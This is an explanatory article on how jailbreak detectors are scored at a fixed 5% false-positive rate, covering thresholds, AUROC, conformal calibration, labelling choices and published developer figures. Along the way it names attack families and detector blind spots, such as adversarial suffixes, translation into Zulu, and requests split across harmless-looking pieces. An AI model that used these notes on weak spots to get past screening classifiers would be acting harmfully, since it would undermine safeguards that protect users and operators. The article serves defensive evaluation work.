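# Evaluating jailbreak classifiers at a fixed 5% false-positive rate: thresholds, bootstrap confidence intervals and random seeds

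## What does it mean to score a jailbreak classifier at a 5% false-positive rate?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the answer anyway. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the model's user. Hiding instructions in a document for the model to read later is called indirect prompt injection.

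A jailbreak classifier, or detector, is a model or rule that scores inputs or conversations to detect jailbreak attempts. The operator blocks anything that scores above a cut-off, or sends it on for a closer check. Some harmless inputs will score high and some attacks will score low, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To compare classifiers despite this trade-off, researchers set each one to flag 5% of benign inputs and report the share of attacks it catches at that setting, called the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate, or TPR at 5% FPR. They use the 5% level mostly to allow comparison with earlier work.

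### From an input to a decision

Some classifiers score only the prompt, before the language model answers, and others score only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in a system at the AI developer Anthropic that used one of each. An attacker could split a request across harmless-looking pieces of a prompt, or have the model answer in terms that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. The replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Human testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. The new rate is about half the old one, though 2 is a small count for estimating a rate.

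A classifier can also work from the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

Other classifiers are language models. A guard model like Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word), so there is no score on which to set a threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability that the model assigns to that first token.

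The classifier gives each input x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. It flags x if s(x) > τ and passes it otherwise.

### The two rates and the curve

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 500 attack inputs and 1,000 benign ones, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Benign inputs | 50 false positives (FP) | 950 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

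The true-positive rate, also known as the detection rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of attack inputs that the classifier flags:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 400 / 500 = 80%

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags:

FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

Each rate uses a single row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs in the test set. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, uses both rows, so it changes with that ratio. In this example, precision is 400 of 450, or 89%.

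Lowering the threshold can only raise the two rates or leave them where they are. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from wartime radar) plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from above the highest score, where both rates are 0, to below the lowest, where both are 100%. TPR at 5% FPR is the height of this curve above the 5% mark. The area under the whole curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign input:

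AUROC = P(s(attack) > s(benign)), with ties counting half

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't use it to predict how a classifier will perform at a particular setting. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a guardrail that uses BERT, an older and fairly small language model. At a threshold of 0.48, the guardrail catches 86% of the positives, and its accuracy and precision imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. At a threshold of 0.13, it catches all of the positives, but the implied false-positive rate rises to about 59%.

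### The evaluation as a procedure

1. Train the classifier, and keep its training data out of every later step.
2. Score a calibration set: held-out benign inputs that serve only to set the threshold. Choose the threshold at which the classifier flags the target FPR, here 5% of them.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Score a test set of other benign inputs and attack inputs. The share of benign inputs above the frozen threshold is the realized FPR, and the share of attack inputs above it is the TPR.

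*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) follows this outline for four detectors that use a model's internal signals. The threshold in step 2 depends only on benign scores, so a researcher can later add a new attack to the test set without changing the threshold.

Step 4 measures the false-positive rate again because a threshold that meets the target on validation data can miss it on test data. One version of *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, had a threshold that kept the FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data, but the realized FPR on test text was 6%. Quoting that version's detection rate on text beside the 0.1% target would therefore mislead. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for the FPR and TPR that belong to a frozen threshold. It also divides the realized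 FPR by the target, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. For SALLIE, the ratio is about 60.

A false-positive rate also needs a stated unit, such as a whole response or a single step within it. *TERM* (2026) studies detectors that check a response repeatedly while the model writes it, and sets each threshold so that at most 5% of benign responses raise an alert at any point in 32 steps. If the 5% applied to each step separately and the steps were independent, about 81% of benign responses would raise at least one alert (1 − 0.95³²).

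### An invented detector

In a made-up example, a detector's benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its attack scores are normally distributed with mean 2.49 and the same standard deviation. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

To flag 5% of benign inputs, the threshold must have 95% of benign scores below it. Φ(τ) = 0.95 gives τ = 1.645. Attack scores sit 2.49 higher on average, so the share of attacks above the threshold is

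TPR = 1 − Φ(τ − 2.49) = Φ(2.49 − τ) = Φ(0.845) ≈ 80%

Stricter targets change only τ:

| FPR | Threshold τ | 2.49 − τ | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.845 | 80% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.164 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | −0.600 | 27% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the threshold lies above the average attack score, so the detector misses most attacks. Its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, is the same in every row. The difference between the two scores is normal with mean 2.49 and standard deviation √2, so it exceeds zero with probability Φ(2.49/√2) = Φ(1.76) ≈ 0.96.

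The invented detector is useful for calculation but is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on any one attack family, meaning a group of attack prompts that share a method. Its results are sometimes close to a real detector's. At an FPR of 6%, it would catch about 83% of attacks, compared with 86% for the BERT guardrail. But Tehabsim and colleagues found a large difference when they tested MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), on several families. For one family, which appends adversarial strings of text to a request, MTK running on the Llama-2 chat model had an AUROC of 0.942. Two normal curves with that AUROC would give a TPR of about 73% at the realized FPR of 5.4%, but the measured TPR was 11.4%. The family's scores were bunched just below the threshold, and at an FPR of 7.6% MTK caught every attack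 in the family.

### What counts as a positive

Every TPR depends on someone's decision about which inputs are the attacks. Researchers use at least three labels, and the same input can be positive under one and negative under another:

| Input | Attack prompt? | Harmful request? | Jailbreak that worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a poison recipe; the model refuses | No | Yes | No |
| The same request inside a role-play script; the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
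| The same request and script; the model answers in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The script around a request for a bread recipe | Depends on the dataset | No | No |

If the positives are attack prompts, TPR measures how well the classifier recognizes attempts, whether or not they would have led to harm. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their own rates this way, after finding that only 3 of 40 completions that counted as harmful under HarmBench, a standard benchmark, met a stricter test of actionable harm. *TERM* gives the same caution about its positives.

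TPR has a different meaning when the label depends on whether the underlying request is harmful, rather than on whether the prompt is an attack. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) treats a request as equally harmful with or without a jailbreak wrapper, and puts harmful and benign requests into identical wrappers. A classifier that had only learned to recognize wrappers would flag both requests or neither. The same classifier might score very well if the label were whether the prompt is an attack. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) also included thousands of harmless requests in jailbreak form, and labeled prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately. Their three annotators still disagreed on these labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal.

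*NeuronFuzz* (2026) counts only successful jailbreaks as positives, includes failed attempts among the negatives, and reports an average detection rate of 87.9% at 5% FPR. Under this labeling, a false positive may be a real attack that failed, and few operators would object to flagging one. The labels also depend on the language model being attacked, since a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

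The term "true positive" can refer to something other than detection. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests a method of disrupting jailbreaks inside the model, and it counts a jailbreak prompt as a true positive if the output is harmless. By this definition, 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts were true positives. That total includes any prompts the model would have refused without the method, so the 78% is not comparable to a detection rate.

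The choice of benign inputs matters as much. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* gives "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" as an example of a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another kind, in which a jailbreak's role-play and persona instructions surround an innocent request. A benign set full of either kind will usually raise the threshold and lower the TPR at 5% FPR.

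### Screening classifiers and judges

Deciding whether a jailbreak worked is also a classification task, and the tools for it have their own false-positive rates. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes an attack J that turns a harmful question q into a prompt p, a model M that answers with a response r, and a judge that returns a verdict on the pair (q, r). The judge sees the undisguised question q and runs afterwards, when no user is waiting. A screening classifier never receives q and has to act on p, or on p and r as the conversation runs.

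A judge's false positive is a failed attack that it counts as a success, which inflates the reported attack success rate. Mu compared six judges with human labels, and the best had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. These rates don't measure how often a screening classifier would interrupt an ordinary user. Judges can also miss successes. The one in the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real ones. Verdicts also depend on the standard for success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) applied a judge that additionally requires the answer to be correct. That judge rejected a substantial fraction of the "successes" in several benchmarks, but confirmed all 77 in one dataset.

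When a judge supplies the labels, its errors affect the screening classifier's score. If 50 of the 1,000 examples labeled negative are successful jailbreaks that the judge missed, a perfect classifier will flag those 50 and appear to have an FPR of 5%.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Even with the labels settled, a second run of the same evaluation would give a somewhat different TPR. Researchers report this variation with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. They often calculate it with the bootstrap, which redraws the data with replacement many times and recalculates the TPR each time.

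Part of the variation comes from the benign inputs used to set the threshold. If the inputs in the invented detector's calibration set happened to get low scores and put τ at 1.5 instead of 1.645, the true FPR would be 6.7% and the TPR would be 84%, even though the detector itself had not improved.

The choice of test inputs also adds random variation to the score, especially in small attack families. The smallest family in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues has 19 prompts, so a single prompt changes its TPR by about 5 percentage points.

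The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, sampling or data splitting, and one seed often controls several of these. In MTK, it determines which reference prompts the detector compares each input with, which attack prompts are used in the test, and the random choices in the algorithm that produces the score. Two MTK runs with different seeds therefore differ in both the detector and the test, so a gap between their results could come from either or both.

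## Why fix the false-positive rate, and why at 5%?

Any classifier can reach a true-positive rate (TPR) of 100% if its threshold is low enough, so a TPR means little without the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs the classifier flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) reports results for two Gemini models prompted to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer short attack prompts than Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.6% against 16.0%) but flagged more short harmless questions about security (14.1% against 6.7%). Both models returned a decision without a score, so there was no threshold to adjust to compare their miss rates at the same false-positive rate.

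When classifiers produce scores, a researcher can set each one's threshold so that they all have the same FPR. Comparing them by accuracy, F1, AUROC or performance at a default threshold seems simpler because it skips this step, but each of these comparisons can mislead.

### Accuracy, F1 and default thresholds

Accuracy is the share of all inputs, attack and benign, that the classifier gets right. F1 combines precision and TPR into one number:

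F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Both depend on the share of attacks in the test set, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same. The table shows the invented detector at 5% FPR, where it catches 80% of attacks:

| Attacks in the test set | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging anything | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 99% | 0.24 |
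| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

When attacks make up 1% of the test set, a classifier that flags nothing has higher accuracy than the detector. F1 doesn't reward flagging nothing, but the detector's F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.03 as attacks become rarer, even though it still catches 80% of them.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* uses equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts in its evaluations. For one attack, it reports that MTK has a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5%. Those rates give an F1 of 0.95 on an evenly split test set, but would give 0.28 if 1% of inputs were jailbreaks.

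Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 makes the problem worse, because the share of benign inputs the classifier flags then depends on the test set's mix of jailbreaks and benign inputs. On an evenly split test set, the invented detector's F1 peaks at a threshold of about 1.17, where the detector flags 12% of benign inputs. That rate results from the even split and is unrelated to what users would tolerate.

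Default thresholds have a different flaw. Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 or 0.7 can look like a neutral place to cut. Suppose a developer converts the invented detector's score s into a probability p that the input is an attack. If π is the share of attacks in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + 2.49s − 3.10

where 3.10 is half of 2.49 squared. With equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs in training, p passes 0.5 at s = 1.245, so the detector flags 10.7% of benign inputs and catches 89% of attacks. If attacks made up only a tenth of the training data, p would pass 0.5 at s = 2.127, and the detector would flag 1.7% of benign inputs and catch 64% of attacks. The two versions rank every input in the same order and have the same ROC curve. A comparison at 0.5 would nevertheless put them 25 percentage points apart. Moving the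 shared cut-off to 0.7 changes the numbers but leaves the problem in place.

### What the AUROC averages over

The AUROC requires no choice of threshold because it averages the TPR equally over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 5% therefore gets only a twentieth of the weight, and the rest goes to thresholds at which the classifier would flag more than one benign input in twenty.

In the worst case, a detector could catch no attacks at all up to an FPR of 5% and every attack beyond it. Its AUROC would be 0.95, almost the same as the invented detector's 0.96. More generally, an AUROC guarantees only that

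TPR at 5% FPR ≥ (AUROC − 0.95) / 0.05

At an FPR of 5%, an AUROC of 0.96 guarantees a TPR of at least 20%, but the guaranteed minimum is zero for any AUROC up to 0.95. At an FPR of 1%, it is zero for any AUROC up to 0.99. Real detectors usually do better than the minimum, but MTK's results for adversarial suffixes on Llama-2, described in the previous section, came close to it.

Tehabsim and colleagues trace the objection to security research by Carlini and colleagues, who argued for reporting the TPR at low FPRs instead. Tehabsim and colleagues' own experiments show how often the objection matters for jailbreak detection. They paired each of four detectors with each of four chat models and tested all 16 pairs on twelve attack families. Besides MTK, the detectors were GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts; HiddenDetect, which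 looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states; and a linear probe. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on prompts from real users.

In 11 of the 16 pairs, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a TPR below 20%. Some of the cases for MTK:

| Chat model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR at the 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Adversarial suffixes (SAA) | 0.918 | 0.2% |
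| Llama-2 | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | Evolved jailbreak templates (AutoDAN) | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 0.928 | 12.4% |

The count of 11 depends heavily on two attack families, adversarial suffixes and Zulu translation. Without the suffixes it drops to 9, and Zulu accounts for 8 of those. But an operator can't choose which attacks arrive, and anyone can translate a request into Zulu.

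The AUROC does reveal failures that no useful threshold could fix. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.09 for the adversarial suffixes, so it nearly always scored these attacks below benign prompts. MTK ranked the same attacks above most benign prompts but still missed them because their scores fell just short of the threshold.

The AUROC can also make a detector look worse than it is at low FPRs. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple baseline that measures how improbable a stretch of text is under a language model. It recognizes strings of gibberish and little else. On Llama-2, its mean AUROC over the twelve families was 0.574, barely better than guessing, while MTK's was 0.935. But with thresholds set for a 1% FPR, the baseline caught 17.1% of attacks on average and MTK caught 12.5%. The baseline caught every attack in the suffix family and few in most of the others, so its TPR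 is useful at a low FPR even though its average over all FPRs is poor.

A partial AUROC, which averages the TPR only up to some maximum FPR, would avoid most of this, but someone still has to choose that maximum.

### Where the 5% comes from

In jailbreak detection, the 5% figure goes back at least to 2024. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) describes a two-step detector. The first step samples several responses from the language model and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. The second estimates how sharply the refusal rate changes when the prompt's numerical representation shifts slightly, and rejects the prompt if the change exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues choose this threshold on benign queries so that the two steps together refuse no more than a user-specified rate σ of them. They write "e.g., 5%" for σ and give no argument for the figure at that point.

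The first step's default cut-off, "more than half", is easy to interpret but awkward, because the second step can only add refusals. If the first step refuses 2% of benign queries, no setting of the second threshold will bring the total below 2%.

The MTK paper compared its detector with seven others, including Gradient Cuff. It set thresholds for a 5% FPR and also analyzed a range of other FPRs, but it too gives no reason for 5% where it sets the target. Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% so that readers can compare their results with MTK's and with earlier evaluations. They add 1% as the target closer to deployment, where false alarms are a greater burden on operators and analysts. Comparability explains why researchers keep using 5% but not why they started there, since any other number would serve as well once enough papers had adopted it.

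A 5% FPR resembles the 5% significance level in statistics. A significance level is the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and an FPR is the chance of flagging a benign input. This similarity doesn't show that one came from the other, and it offers little support for choosing 5%, because a scientist might run a handful of tests in a study while a screening classifier may make millions of decisions a day.

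### The advantage of 5% with few benign inputs

The best practical argument for 5% is that a small sample of benign prompts gives a more stable threshold at 5% than at a lower rate. The MTK experiments on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimizes against the detector, used 200 benign prompts to set each threshold. A 5% target puts 10 of those prompts above the threshold, but a 1% target puts only 2 there, so a couple of unusual prompts can move the threshold a long way.

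In samples of 200 benign inputs, the number scoring above the true 5% threshold follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.1, or about 31% of the mean. For the true 1% threshold, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, or about 70% of the mean. In about 13% of samples, no input scores above the true 1% threshold (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

With a 5% target, an error of one standard deviation would put the invented detector's true FPR at roughly 3.5% or 6.5%, and its TPR at 75% or 84%. With a 1% target, the true FPR would be roughly 0.3% or 1.7%, and the TPR 40% or 64%. Two research groups using the same detector and different benign prompts would get fairly similar results at the 5% target but could get very different ones at the 1% target.

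More benign data removes most of this advantage. With 1,000 benign inputs, ten lie above a 1% threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues used about that many real-user prompts for each of their calibration sets. A 0.1% threshold needs 10,000 inputs to leave ten above it. Measuring the realized FPR also takes data. Tehabsim and colleagues measured theirs on 500 other prompts, so 1% was 5 prompts, and their realized rates at the 1% target ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%.

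### False alarms when attacks are rare

An operator also needs to know the precision, which falls as attacks become rarer. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. The invented detector would produce these results:

| FPR | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
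|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 560 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 270 | 999 | 21% |

At 5% FPR, the detector raises about 62 false alarms for each attack it catches. If a flag blocks the prompt, nearly 50,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If a flag sends the prompt to a human reviewer, almost all the prompts the reviewer reads will be harmless. Moving to 0.1% FPR cuts the false alarms to fewer than four per attack caught, but the detector then misses 730 of the 1,000 attacks.

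The result is sensitive to the assumed rate of one attack per thousand prompts. At 5% FPR, 14% of flags would be correct if one prompt in a hundred were an attack, and 0.16% if one in ten thousand were.

A researcher could reply that 5% is only for comparing classifiers and that an operator can choose a stricter threshold later. This works if the better classifier at 5% is also the better one at 1%. In the results of Tehabsim and colleagues, it sometimes isn't. The figures are mean TPRs over the twelve families:

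| Chat model | Detector | TPR at the 5% target | TPR at the 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | MTK | 74% | 17% |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | MTK | 61% | 16% |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 51% | 29% |

On both models, MTK leads at 5% and the linear probe leads clearly at 1%. The probe's mean of 42% on Llama-3 is the highest that any of the four detectors reached on any model at the 1% target. An operator who needs a 1% FPR but relies on results at 5% could choose the wrong detector for these models.

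### Operating points at AI developers

The false-positive rates that AI developers publish are mostly well below 5%, but they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifier system refused 0.38% of production traffic. This traffic includes attacks, so the FPR is very unlikely to be higher. The system refused 3,800 requests per million, compared with about 50,000 at an FPR of 5%. Cunningham and colleagues still list this refusal rate, along with a 23% increase in computing cost, among the factors that limited the system's use.

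A higher false-positive rate is acceptable when a flag has milder consequences. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its later two-stage design, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra compute, and the user never notices it. If the first stage flagged 5% of traffic, the second classifier would run on one exchange in twenty. TPR at 5% FPR would be a realistic measure for such a first stage, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

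Anthropic also has Claude, its language model, assess each conversation for harm right after responding. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments lead only to further review and don't block anything. Although a false alarm doesn't affect the user, the company chose a reported FPR of 1%, a fifth of the research convention, perhaps because someone or something has to review the flags. The reported detection rates, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority cases, are measured on conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, so they aren't TPRs in the sense used so far. A harmful conversation that both systems missed would not lower either figure.

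IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, would trigger a switch to a less powerful model. This figure is an upper limit on the share of all sessions, each of which may contain many prompts, so it isn't comparable with an FPR per prompt. Users complained about false positives within hours of the release, and an immunologist said that standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards.

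Those false positives were partly deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that skilled attackers would pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. The FPR on harmless biology questions was therefore close to 100% at launch. Anthropic has accepted rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the subject and on what happens to a flagged request, so no single research target can represent them all.

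### Weighing the errors instead

The alternative to fixing the FPR is to state how much each kind of error matters and let the threshold follow. Kramár and colleagues did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the misuse detection Google now runs on Gemini. They chose the threshold τ that minimizes a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

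weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and each wᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for overtriggering, the paper's term for false positives on ordinary prompts unrelated to cyberattacks, and 5 for missed attacks. False positives on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, have a weight of 2. Kramár and colleagues explain that they want the probes to almost never flag ordinary prompts but can accept an occasional flag on a hard negative. A single FPR target can't set separate limits for the two kinds of prompt. If a benign set mixes them, a classifier can meet a 5% target by flagging almost no ordinary prompts and many security questions, or the other way round.

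According to the paper's list of datasets, the validation data contain only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. Choosing the threshold therefore comes down to minimizing 10 × FPR + (1 − TPR). For the invented detector, the minimum lies where the density of attack scores is ten times the density of benign scores:

e^(2.49τ − 3.10) = 10, so τ = 2.17

At that threshold the FPR is 1.5% and the TPR is 63%. The FPR now depends on the weights and the detector's score distributions, so a different detector with the same weights would have a different FPR.

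The same calculation also works in reverse, to find the costs that a fixed FPR implies. If a share π of inputs are attacks, a threshold minimizes the total cost when

density ratio at τ = (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a miss)

At the invented detector's 5% threshold, the density ratio is 2.7. With one attack per thousand prompts, an FPR of 5% minimizes total harm only if a missed attack does as much harm as about 370 false alarms. For an FPR of 1% the figure is about 68, and for 0.1% about 10. An operator guarding against help with biological weapons might well consider a miss far worse than 370 false alarms, while one worried about rude jokes may not consider it as bad as even 10. The ten-to-one weighting in the Gemini work corresponds to about 100 false alarms per miss at the same attack rate.

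Weighted errors make published results harder to compare. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested had FPRs between 0.1% and 1.9% on ordinary short prompts. One probe, designed by an automated search, flagged 0.1% of these prompts and missed 9.7% of short attacks. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. On these two datasets, the ten-to-one weighting favors the first probe, by 10.7 to 15.6, while equal weighting favors the second, by 9.3 to 9.8. A reader would need the probes' scores or ROC curves to find out which one catches more attacks at the same FPR.

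## How is the threshold set on held-out data?

The usual method sorts the scores of held-out benign inputs and reads the threshold off the sorted list. With n calibration inputs, the steps are:

1. Score all n inputs with the finished classifier.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest: s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎.
3. Choose a rank k and set the threshold τ = s₍ₖ₎.
4. Flag a new input x if s(x) > τ.

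If no two scores are equal, n − k of the calibration inputs lie above the threshold. With 200 inputs and a 5% target, k = 191 is a slightly better choice than the plain 95% quantile, k = 190, which leaves 10 inputs (exactly 5%) above the threshold.

The calibration inputs must be new to the classifier. Training lowers the scores of benign training examples, so a threshold based on them would be too low and would flag too many new benign inputs. MTK compares each input with a set of reference prompts, including 300 from Dolly, a dataset of curated instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated detectors on 200 Dolly prompts that were not in MTK's benign reference set. They also removed duplicates and any prompt that appeared in both the calibration and test data.

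### Why rank 191 and not 190

The argument for 191 comes from split conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to guarantee a limit on a model's error rate. It assumes that the calibration inputs and the next benign input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same population.

Add one new benign input to the 200 calibration inputs and rank all 201 scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201. The classifier flags the new input only if at least k calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so without ties

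P(a new benign input is flagged) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

For k = 190 this is 11/201, or 5.47%. For k = 191 it is 10/201, or 4.98%. To keep the probability at or below a target α, k must be at least (1 − α)(n + 1), and the smallest whole number that qualifies is

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only lower the probability, because an input that ties with the threshold passes.

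Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, also derive this rank as a correction to the plain quantile. Because the share of calibration inputs above a threshold is a noisy estimate of the true FPR, they aim for a slightly lower share, α − (1 − α)/n. With 200 inputs that is 4.525%, which allows 9 inputs above the threshold and again gives k = 191. The average FPR cannot be exactly 5% with 200 inputs, because the attainable rates are whole multiples of 1/(n + 1) (*Conformal Tradeoffs*, 2026). The two nearest to 5% are 4.98% and 5.47%.

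A correction of half a percentage point hardly matters at a 5% target, but it is relatively larger at stricter targets. With 200 inputs and a 1% target, the plain quantile gives an average FPR of 1.49%, about 50% above the target, while the conformal rank gives 0.995%.

Some papers express the rule as a p-value. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use p-values to test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a method missing from their calibration data. For a score s(x), the p-value is

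p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If p(x) is computed from benign calibration scores, flagging every input with p(x) ≤ 0.05 gives the same decisions as a threshold set at the conformal rank. Qian and colleagues warn that the p-values of successive inputs can't be treated as independent, because they all use the same calibration sample. If that sample happened to score low, too many benign inputs will get small p-values for as long as the operator uses it.

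### The false-positive rate of a single threshold

The 4.98% is an average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. The threshold from the one set actually drawn has its own true FPR, which may be well above or below that average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only this average.

For continuous scores, the spread around the mean has an exact formula. Give each calibration input a number u, the share of all benign inputs that score above it. Nobody knows these shares, but they behave like n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true FPR is the u of the input at rank k, which is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of the n numbers. Such an ordered value follows a Beta distribution:

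true FPR ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k)

At a 5% target, its standard deviation is close to √(0.05 × 0.95 / (n + 2)). With the conformal rank, the distribution gives:

| Calibration inputs | Rank k | Inputs above the threshold | Average true FPR | Range in 95% of calibration sets | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 191 | 9 | 4.98% | 2.4% to 8.4% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 5.00% | 3.7% to 6.4% | 48% |
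| 10,000 | 9,501 | 499 | 5.00% | 4.6% to 5.4% | 49% |

Narrowing the range of likely false-positive rates to within about one percentage point of the 5% target takes roughly 1,800 benign inputs, and halving that margin takes four times as many. More data makes any excess over 5% smaller, but the chance of exceeding 5% stays near one half.

The formula does not depend on the classifier, so the spread is the same for a poor detector and an excellent one. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) extends the result to the error rate measured on a finite batch of new inputs, which adds sampling variation of its own. If a researcher calibrates on 200 inputs and measures the realized FPR on 500 others, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 from the threshold alone. With 1,000 calibration inputs,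 the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 points, mostly because of the variation from the 500 test inputs. A realized FPR of 6% in such an evaluation therefore doesn't indicate that the calibration went wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for the average FPR assuming only exchangeable data, but the Beta distribution, which describes the spread, requires independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the 200 prompts came from 40 users who each sent five near-copies of one question. The scores would carry little more information than 40 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the true FPR would be about 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.5. Removing exact duplicates would not fix this because the near-copies would remain.

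### Keeping the rate below 5% with high probability

An operator who has promised to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts may not accept a 45% chance of breaking that promise. Neyman-Pearson classification addresses this case by trying to miss as few positives as possible while keeping the FPR below a limit.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the ordinary approach on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, half from each class on average. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured FPR over five subsets of the data, did no better. The failure rate matches the Beta distribution, under which a plain quantile of 500 benign scores exceeds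 the target FPR about 55% of the time.

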